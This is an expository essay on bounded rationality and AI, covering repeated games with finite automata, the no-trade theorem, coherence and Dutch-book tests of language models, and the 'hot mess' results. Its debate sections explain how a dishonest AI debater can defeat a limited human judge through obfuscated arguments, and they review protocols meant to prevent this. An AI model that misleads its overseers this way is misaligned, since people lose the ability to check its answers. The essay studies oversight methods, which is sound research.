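Predicting an advanced AI system from the theory of bounded optimality requires knowing the machine, the class of environments and the measure of utility. A forecaster who knows none of these can't get a figure from the theory. In the mail-sorting example, the best possible result was 64%, 77% or 80%, depending on the speed of the machine and the pattern of arrivals. The theory also assumes that the designer has found the best program. Training a neural network is a search for a good program on given hardware, but nobody has proved that any large trained network is the best its hardware could run.

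Analysing a logically omniscient agent requires fewer facts about the machine than analysing a bounded-optimal one. Suppose one address in fifty is so smudged that it could equally well be either of two zip codes. Even a logically omniscient sorter would get half of those letters wrong on average, so no machine can average more than 99%. A forecaster can calculate this limit without knowing who will build the sorter or how fast it will be. But the limit is the same whether the machine sorts 64% of letters correctly or 98%, so it gives no reason to expect either result.

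Bounded optimality is the better guide to how a system below that limit will behave, though mostly to its tendencies. If the system may have to act at any moment, it should have a rough answer ready early and improve it while time remains, as some language models might do by spending more computation on harder questions. It should also take shortcuts that fail in rare cases, because bounded optimality is defined by average performance. KataGo misjudges certain rings of stones, which is the kind of fault one would expect from such shortcuts, although nobody has shown that KataGo is optimal for its hardware. An adversary who seeks out those rare cases changes the class of environments, so the program may no longer be the best one for its machine.

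Forecasters could make more exact predictions if the best designs stayed roughly the same as machines improved. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would do so over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither so small that a slight change alters the best design nor so powerful that it can compute the classically optimal decision. They also expect the best designs to be "rather arcane", so a forecaster who knew that a system was bounded-optimal might still be unable to tell how it works.

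## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and AI debate: theorems that assume unlimited players

Bounded optimality compares programs in a fixed class of environments. When an environment contains other agents, limits on their reasoning matter too, and a result that holds for unlimited players can reverse for limited ones. The best-known example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the number of rounds is known, two players who reason perfectly can earn a third as many points as two very simple machines.

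### Backward induction

Aaronson uses a version of the game in which each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players meet for exactly 100 rounds and both know it. Both defect in round 100, because neither can retaliate afterwards. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning works back to round 1. Each player gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout. If the number of rounds were unknown or infinite, the players could rationally cooperate for fear of retaliation.

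Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it resembles the search that solves Nim. Its conclusion, that neither player ever cooperates, holds in every Nash equilibrium. In the last round in which a player might cooperate, that player would gain a point by defecting instead. The worst the opponent could do afterwards is defect in every remaining round, which would have happened anyway. Abraham Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this is true even if the players can communicate, yet people in experiments cooperate some of the time.

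### Players that cannot count to 100

Perfect players choose from every possible strategy. Neyman remarks that writing down the number of strategies for 100 rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He and others have studied players limited to strategies that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a simple model of a machine with limited memory, which it represents as a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move, needs only two states.

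Against tit-for-tat, the best plan in a 100-round game is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 301 points instead of 300. Defecting earlier loses more points to retaliation than it gains. An automaton needs 100 states to carry out this plan. Its opponent cooperates in every round, so an automaton that entered the same state twice in the first 99 rounds would loop and never defect. If both players have at least 2 states but fewer than 100, neither can improve on tit-for-tat, so cooperating in all 100 rounds is an equilibrium. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* course give the same rule for *n* rounds and players with at least 2 but fewer than *n* states.

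Cooperation can survive even if only one player has a limit. Suppose one player has at most 50 states and uses tit-for-tat. The other has no limit, plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and defects in the last. The unlimited player gets 301 points and the limited one gets 297. The limited player would score more by defecting from round 99, but it cannot count that far. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and each gets about three times as much as it would if both were unlimited.

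### Neyman's theorem

Neyman proved a more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let *T* be the number of rounds, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the largest numbers of states the two players' automata can have. For every positive whole number *k* there is a number *T*₀ such that, if *T* ≥ *T*₀ and

*T*^(1/*k*) ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂) ≤ max(*m*₁, *m*₂) ≤ *T*^*k*,

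then the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies with an average payoff per round within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. A mixed strategy here means choosing an automaton at random. For example, with *k* = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, and each player would average at least 2.5 points per round, provided that 10,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

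A player with 100 million states can count to 10,000, so an inability to count doesn't fully explain the theorem. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later proved a similar result by making the players use up each other's memory. As the Illinois slides describe it, each player begins with a random series of moves, called a business card, and both players have to remember both cards. They play a few rounds to even out the scores, then alternate between long periods of cooperation and checks that they still remember the cards. If a player fails a check, the other defects for the rest of the game. There are about a million possible cards of 20 moves, and an automaton needs a different state for each card it might have to recall. If the cards are long enough, a player cannot both remember them and keep track of when the game will end.

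When both automata are exponentially large, the result is the same as for unlimited players. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium if both players have at least 2^(*n*−1) states in an *n*-round game, or about 6 × 10^29 states for 100 rounds.

A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in 2^*b* different states, so 99 bits are enough to reach that number, and any phone has far more. Neyman's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two ordinary computers to cooperate over 100 rounds. It becomes relevant when the number of rounds is large compared with the number of bits that at least one player can devote to the game.

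Even then, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two automata that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever their size. Neyman's later generalisation, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proves that as a two-player game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs come to include every feasible combination that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. This holds if at least one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially and neither automaton is too small.

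Others object that this is a poor explanation of why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the method of exhausting a machine's memory with a complicated pattern of play, because any noise breaks the pattern. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, two players have only a 13% chance of completing 100 rounds without an error, and an error during a check could end the cooperation for good. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) also finds the strategies too complex to be a satisfactory explanation. It proposes deducting points for computation instead of setting a fixed limit on it. In the 100-round game, counting the rounds can gain at most one point against tit-for-tat, so a player who would lose more than that by counting does better to use tit-for-tat. People can count to 100, so this seems a more believable account of them than a fixed limit.

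### Encryption

Public-key encryption would not be secure in a world of unlimited reasoners. The recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a private key that decrypts it. An unlimited eavesdropper could break any such system, not only those based on factoring, by generating every possible pair of keys until one matched the published key and so revealed the private key.

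A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that encryption is secure against eavesdroppers with limited computing power. Such a proof would cover only the worst cases, but people choose their keys at random, so random instances must be hard too. Aaronson says almost all complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are hard on average. For a few problems, such as calculating discrete logarithms, which some encryption systems rely on, researchers have proved that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones, but not how hard the hardest ones are.

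Aaronson also describes a kind of mathematical proof that is convincing only if the prover has limited computing power. If certain conjectures are correct, making a false statement look true would take the prover more than polynomial time. An unlimited prover could do it, so a reader who trusts such a proof is assuming that the prover's computing power is limited.

### The no-trade theorem

The no-trade theorem concerns people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different private information. If one of them offers to sell a share for $50, the offer is evidence that the seller knows something bad about it. Rational buyers take this into account, so no price appeals to both sides. People trade a lot in real markets, which economists usually explain by differences in people's beliefs.

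Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, look for an explanation in computational limits instead. Each of their two players commits to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats itself, and its computing power is the length of the repeating part. A player's payoff is its long-run average. They let both players' power grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. In this limit, every finite two-player game has an equilibrium if and only if, from some point in that growth onward, the players' power is never exactly equal.

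Matching pennies shows why. If both players repeat a sequence of 100 moves, the player who wants the choices to differ can play the opposite of the other's sequence and win every round. The other player would then switch to match it, and so on without end. But if one sequence has 100 moves and the other has 101, every move in one meets every move in the other exactly once over 10,100 rounds, so only the number of heads in each sequence matters. If both players choose heads about half the time, neither can gain more than about 1% by changing their sequence. Li and Deng also show that if players may pretend to be weaker than they are, matching pennies has no equilibrium at all.

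This is a neat result about computation, but we can learn little about markets from it. In Li and Deng's model, "trade" means only that the players fail to reach an equilibrium. Nobody buys or sells anything, and the players have no private information. The lack of an equilibrium also depends on the rule that each player must commit to a single sequence. If both could toss coins to choose their sequences, equally powerful players could break even at matching pennies, and neither could gain by changing.

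Neyman reviews a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about endlessly repeated matching pennies between automata of different sizes. An automaton with 100 states can repeat a random sequence of 100 moves. To predict the repeats, its opponent has to remember the whole sequence, which takes about 2^100 states, or 100 bits of memory. As the automata grow, the larger one can win almost every round if its number of states is a large enough exponential in the smaller one's. If its number of states grows more slowly than any exponential in the smaller one's, the smaller automaton can keep the score approximately even.

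### Debate before a limited judge

Some AI safety researchers have used unlimited players to analyse a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. They hope lies will be easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge can reach correct answers to questions that no person could answer unaided.

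They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the judge. A judge working alone can handle the problems in P, and one who checks a single argument from a helper can handle those in NP. With two opposing debaters and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes all of NP and is probably much larger. An example of a problem in PSPACE is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

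"AI Safety via Debate" proves that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 78,500. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. Since the two answers must add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the same question about it. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to a 100-digit number, the debate would take about 333 rounds. A debater who gives the correct count at every step cannot lose.

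Another theorem shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single unlimited prover. But Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, notes that this theorem does not hold when the verifier must consult human judgement as a black box. The theorem's methods need a question with a precise mathematical form. This is one reason for using two debaters.

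### When an honest debater cannot find the error

Optimal play requires the honest debater to know which part of a false argument is wrong. Researchers later realised that an honest debater might know an argument is false without being able to find the mistake, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. The honest debater knows the claim is false because the number fails the test based on powers of 2. The dishonest debater argues that no number up to the square root divides it, since there is no divisor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. One of those two statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. Guessing the correct half in every round, as the range is repeatedly halved, would be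 like getting heads about 1,000 times in a row. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing where the divisor is.

In this example, the honest debater could win by explaining the test to the judge, if the rules allowed it. On other questions, the honest debater may have no such alternative, and the debater with the false claim would then win.

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the assumptions. It considers questions that the honest debater can answer in a polynomial number of steps, each of which the judge can check. The dishonest debater may use exponentially more computation. If it gives a false account of the steps, the honest debater can carry them out and find the first difference. This solves the problem for such questions, but Nayebi objects that it excludes many others. An AI system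 might find a good answer quickly without being able to produce a record of its reasoning short enough for a person to check. The protocol also needs a judge whose answers are correct and unbiased.

The same three researchers tried to cover more questions in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and need not know which is false. For example, if the prover divides the possible divisors of the 600-digit number into 1,000 ranges, an estimator with no idea where the divisor is can give each range a 99.9% chance of not containing it. The proof uses a condition much like the one for logical induction. The prover must not be able to find a test that separates the estimator's probabilities from the true answers by more than a small amount, though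 the probabilities need not match the truth in each case.

This protocol instead assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. The argument about divisors is not stable, because raising the probability for each range from 99.9% to 100% would change the conclusion from "certainly not prime" to "certainly prime". An argument that relied on the average of 1,000 separate estimates would be stable. If the argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. However, many correct arguments are unstable, including long mathematical proofs in which every step has to hold, and nobody knows how many important questions stable arguments can settle.

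Both protocols also leave open whether training would produce debaters that use the winning strategy. Debaters trained by self-play could have hidden weaknesses like KataGo's.

### How many messages agreement takes

Nayebi studies a problem that is demanding even for unlimited agents. He builds on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same starting probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. Aaronson proved that two such agents will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states of the world. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, multiplied by some constant.

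People and AI systems may not start with the same probabilities, so Nayebi drops that assumption. In his model, *N* agents work on *M* tasks, each with at most *D* possible states. For every task there is a quantity between 0 and 1 that the agents want to estimate, and they count as aligned when their estimates are within ε of one another for every task, with a total chance of failure of at most δ. He proves that the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

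*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one task and two agents, this becomes *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if 100 yes-or-no facts describe the task, *D* is 2^100, or about 10^30. Nayebi concludes that alignment is impractical in realistic settings, even for fully rational agents with unlimited computation.

That conclusion goes further than the formula supports, because the formula is an upper bound. That many messages are always enough, but a cleverer method might need far fewer. Nayebi's lower bound is better evidence of a real obstacle. He reports that when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, no method can avoid the growth in communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. How much this matters in practice depends on whether alignment requires separate agreement on so many tasks. An employer can trust an employee without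 first settling every possible question with them, and Nayebi looks for conditions that would make alignment easier, such as avoiding the huge number of task states.

In Nayebi's analysis, agents with limited computation and noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but the time they need grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

### Which results carry over to weaker agents

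Nayebi treats his model as a best case, so anything inefficient in it should be at least as inefficient in practice. This reasoning works for his lower bound, because unlimited agents can use any method that limited agents can, so limited agents cannot need fewer messages than the bound. It does not work for his upper bound, because limited agents may be unable to carry out the method that the unlimited agents use.

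This is johnswentworth's argument about relaxed problems, and it also applies to a single agent in a fixed environment. If an unlimited player cannot force a win from a certain chess position, no real program can either.

Two unlimited players get 100 points each in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but two small automata can get 300 each, so the equilibrium between unlimited players does not set an upper limit on what weaker players can score. The upper limit for any player, unlimited or not, is 400 points, because no round is worth more than 4 points. The equilibrium score of 100 depends on what the other player can do, and weakening both players changes it.

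Taking strategies away from the players can create an equilibrium by removing a strategy that one of them would have gained by switching to. For example, tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium when neither player can cooperate 99 times and then defect. It can also destroy an equilibrium by removing the strategies the equilibrium needs, as in matching pennies when the players cannot randomise. To tell which will happen, we have to examine the strategies that limited players can carry out.

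Proofs that assume optimal play need the same kind of examination. In the 2018 debate theorem, a truthful debater has a winning strategy, but a limited debater may be unable to find it. An ideal result sometimes still holds under limits, as Aaronson showed for Aumann's theorem with a limited number of messages, but he needed a new proof. The two later debate protocols also came with new proofs, and each proof covers a smaller set of questions than the original theorem.

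## Language models: whether more capable systems come closer to the ideal

The study of ideal agents would be a better guide to future AI if systems became more like those agents as they grew more capable. Many AI safety researchers have expected more capable systems to be more coherent, meaning that their preferences and probabilities contradict one another less. Coherence is only part of the ideal, since a coherent forecaster can still know very little. But it is the easiest part to test, because a tester can look for bets that a system would accept and be certain to lose.

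### The argument from exploitation

The essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* rejects the argument for coherence, which it sets out in three steps. The first premise is that agents without coherent preferences are vulnerable to dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own standards than some alternative would. The second is that superintelligent agents are unlikely to follow such strategies. The conclusion is that they will have coherent preferences, or something close to them.

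Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will swap to juice, then to coffee, then back to tea, and end up three pennies poorer. An agent that noticed this could correct its preferences, and training that rewarded it for keeping its money would tend to correct them too.

Incoherent probabilities make forecasts less accurate than they could be, even when nobody is betting. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, and the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the truth. The penalties total 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both forecasts to 50% would reduce the total to 0.50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known theorem that generalises this example. For any incoherent set of forecasts, the nearest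 coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible case.

Training for accuracy therefore pushes a model somewhat towards coherence, even without an opponent to exploit its incoherence. However, the gain in accuracy can be very small, and finding the nearest coherent set of probabilities requires knowing how the claims are logically related. Checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so an agent with limited computing power may manage it only for small groups of claims.

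### Realism about rationality

In a 2018 essay, "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo questioned the mindset behind this argument. He used the title phrase for a mindset in which a simple and powerful theory of intelligence seems likely to exist. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly and use in precise predictions, or more like evolutionary fitness, which is a useful idea but depends on countless details of an animal's body and surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence was like momentum. He also doubted that contradictory beliefs are always a serious fault in someone who is good at avoiding losses from them.

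Defenders can reply that biologists have exact mathematics about fitness too. George Price's equation, for example, relates the change in a trait's average to how the trait varies with the number of offspring. But the equation does not predict which animals will thrive. Similarly, the probability axioms rule out some combinations of beliefs without determining which beliefs a capable system will have.

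### Whether avoiding losses requires coherence

In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people cite do not prove that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid dominated strategies. His argument concerns agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome plus $100 to the holiday alone, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. It could swap Rome and the $100 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome alone, losing $100. But it can avoid the loss by never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

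No utility function describes these preferences. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, Rome with the $100 and Rome without it would both have the same utility as Oslo, and therefore the same utility as each other.

According to *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, Yudkowsky replied by asking for an example of what such an agent would do. The holiday agent's behaviour is one example, since its willingness to swap Oslo for Rome depends on what it turned down earlier. But if it gave up Rome and the $100 for Oslo and then kept Oslo, an observer could explain both choices as a simple preference for Oslo.

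The alignment researchers johnswentworth and David Lorell made a different reply in 2023. They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one possible trade gives the first member 3 points and takes 1 from the second, another does the reverse, and the two are equally likely to come up. If the members use their vetoes, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes up, each gains 1 point on average, and the committee acts as if it were maximising the members' total. This gives some agents with incomplete preferences a reason to become coherent, but only if they can foresee such trades and bind themselves in advance.

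*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that a superintelligence would have to be incoherent, because making discoveries means pursuing goals with unknown results. In its example, a scientist searches for alien life with no idea whether the search is more likely to end in an invasion, peaceful contact or a Nobel Prize. The decision to search therefore seems to belong in several places in the scientist's preference ranking. The scientist loses nothing by searching, because they value the search itself.

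The example does not establish incoherence. In standard decision theory, an agent ranks the possible results of the search and values the search at their probability-weighted average. The essay's objection is that any such probabilities would be arbitrary, but arbitrary probabilities can still be coherent. A scientist who values searching for its own sake also has a coherent preference. The essay's appeal to logical omniscience is more convincing. No real agent knows everything its beliefs imply, so none can be sure its beliefs are consistent. This rules out perfect coherence, but the original argument is only for approximate coherence.

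### What training rewards

Training can remove only incoherence that affects a model's score. Dragonevskiy gives a simple case in which pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text, leaves a contradiction in place. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts some claim and half from an author who always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. If the model traded at these probabilities, a bettor could buy a share in the claim at 30 cents, sell it at 70 cents and make 40 cents whether the claim is true or false.

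More text or a larger model would not help, because these are the correct predictions. Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has made no Bayesian error, since style is evidence about which author is writing. This becomes a problem when people use the model as an adviser, because the style of their question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Companies train models further after pretraining, and the theorem does not rule out removing the contradiction at that stage.

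### Betting against language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could be certain of winning by betting against a model's forecasts. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be formed from them, such as a return in either of the middle two ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

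In one case, a model gave one range a probability of 40.00%, the next range 38.33%, and the two together 81.67%. A bettor could buy a third of a share in each range, sell a third of a share in the combination, and make about 1.1 cents whatever happened. The researchers measured incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes.

This profit averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors (Brier scores) from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

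That correlation supports the idea that coherence accompanies forecasting skill, but general capability was a poorer guide to coherence. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest guaranteed profit, although the test included newer and generally stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar tested only forecasts of stock returns, so the ranking might differ for another subject or if the questions were asked differently.

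They studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail and found that its answers became less coherent when they added questions about two stocks or several days together, or when the prompt contained irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some of these remarks made the guaranteed profit about ten times larger. But when they asked all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. The model could therefore make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together, much as Gaifman's limited reasoner has to be coherent only about the sentences it is considering.

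Other researchers have found a link between consistency and accuracy. In 2025 Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a set of consistency checks for language model forecasters. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) reports that the results correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy and could be calculated only once the outcomes were known. The checks can therefore give some indication of a forecaster's accuracy before the events happen, although a forecaster that is certain of one wrong outcome would pass every check.

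A forecaster can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it gives rain a 60% chance today but would give 50% on average after seeing tomorrow's evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of the forecaster's money that a bettor could be certain of taking. This share is *D* / (1 + *D*), where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Here *D* is 0.1, so the bettor could be certain of taking about 9%.

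### The same claim in two formats

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests for three simple faults. A model may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, rate a narrow event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, or give probabilities that do not add up to 100% for an event and its opposite.

Dragonevskiy looked for similar faults in four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Dragonevskiy put the same claims to each model in two formats, as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The table gives the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, first for bets within one format and then for bets across the two.

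| Model | Parameters | Within a format (median) | Between formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 2.4 cents | 15.1 cents |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.0 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.01 cents | 6.4 cents |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 1.9 cents | 7.0 cents |

Dragonevskiy said in advance that a median below 5 cents for every model would count as negligible incoherence, and accepted that verdict for bets within a format. Dragonevskiy decided to examine bets between formats only after seeing the first results, so they are weaker evidence. Profits from these bets do not fall steadily as models get larger. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but bettors could make more than 40 cents per dollar against it on typical bets about mountain heights and river lengths.

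The low figures within a format may also make the larger models look closer to the ideal than they are. The 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 100%. A model that gives 100% to a false claim and all its paraphrases is coherent about them, so some of the apparent progress towards coherence is overconfidence.

Dragonevskiy also trained copies of the smallest model to answer factual questions. Their accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but they became less coherent. The guaranteed profit on chains of comparisons, such as whether one mountain is higher than a second and the second higher than a third, rose from 0.4 to 2 cents.

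Other copies also received a penalty equal to a simulated bettor's profit, and another for inaccurate probabilities on known facts. They were right about 85% of new facts. The bettor's profit on chains of comparisons fell to 0.15 cents, and its profit between formats was 4.1 cents, compared with 11.6 cents after ordinary training. Without the penalty for inaccuracy, some copies had assigned 50% to everything, which is coherent but useless. The method was less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four training runs ended with accuracy near chance.

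A single researcher ran the experiment on small models, but the results suggest that coherence depends more on what training rewards than on model size.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He had asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher on intelligence usually ranked lower on coherence. This is evidence about people's impressions. Sohl-Dickstein and others later looked for a way to measure the effect in AI models.

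Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The researchers wanted to know whether the failures of advanced AI would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. To measure this, they separated bias, the error in a model's average answer, from variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 109 half the time and 111 otherwise has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 1. A model that alternates between 90 and 110 has no bias and a variance of 100. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is about 1% for the first model and 100% for the second.

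The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Variance made up a larger share of the errors on questions where the models reasoned for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the errors in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

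The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

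### What the hot mess results measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a fraction, so a model that almost never makes mistakes can score close to 100% if its few mistakes are random. He also notes that in the Gemma 3 family of models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. He still defended the method, because he expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

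RobertM's objection about the fraction is correct, but the measurement is still useful because averaging several attempts can reduce a model's remaining errors if they are random. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's possible answers than a short one can. The variety in answers would then come from the questions, and the experiment would be weak evidence about the models.

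Error-incoherence also differs from vulnerability to a Dutch book. A model that always gives 90% to rain and 90% to no rain answers consistently, but someone could sell it a pair of bets that it is sure to lose money on. GPT-OSS-120B was somewhat like this. About 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions of the stock test, so averaging them reduced its incoherence only slightly. The hot mess results therefore neither support nor refute the argument from exploitation, which concerns contradictions between a model's beliefs or preferences.

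A commenter on RobertM's post also suggests distinguishing how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well they could, from how much the system can combine to do a task. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems, but their knowledge fits together less well. The commenter thinks the first superintelligence might be incoherent in the former sense and still be extremely dangerous.

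### Whether models spend thinking time well

When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Attempts that happened to run unusually long were more variable and no more accurate, possibly because the model was stuck. Neither result shows whether thinking time makes a model's probabilities more coherent.

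In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked whether models reason as a resource-rational agent would, weighing the benefit of reasoning against the computation it requires. They wrote 3,000 puzzles in which two of up to 16 on-off variables determined a result, and the model had to identify the pair from a series of trials. It could check one pair at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that did not fit. Elimination can be quicker, but it requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

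The number of pairs a trial eliminates depends on the rule. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. Suppose eight variables are on in one trial and the result is positive. If the rule requires both variables in the pair to be on, 28 pairs remain. If it requires exactly one to be on, 64 remain.

Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models mostly tested pairs one at a time when a puzzle had few variables, and switched towards elimination as the number grew. They switched less, or hardly at all, when the rule was that exactly one variable must be on. Their answers became longer as the puzzles became larger. DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, stayed almost perfectly accurate, while DeepSeek V3 became less accurate on the rules for which elimination works badly.

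Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation. The models' change of strategy supports part of this conclusion, because they adapted to how useful elimination was. But the researchers did not set a penalty for reasoning or work out when an ideal agent would stop, and almost any step-by-step method writes more when there are more cases to check. A stronger test would increase the penalty for each word and see whether the models stopped earlier. Psychologists have run similar tests on people making estimates.

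More reasoning can also bring a model's choices closer to game theory's ideal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In theory, the second player accepts any positive amount, but people often reject low offers. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites a 2024 study in which models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution. In another study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%, although the theoretical solution is to defect. Teo argues that models often reproduce solutions to famous games from their training text. If so, their choices in these games are poor evidence of how they would reason about a new one.

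### Mathematics and coherence

By the second half of 2026, the strongest evidence that models were getting better at deduction came from mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results. The company estimated that finding these solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its ordinary prices (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then used the same model to prepare the papers, and it wrote formal versions of the arguments.

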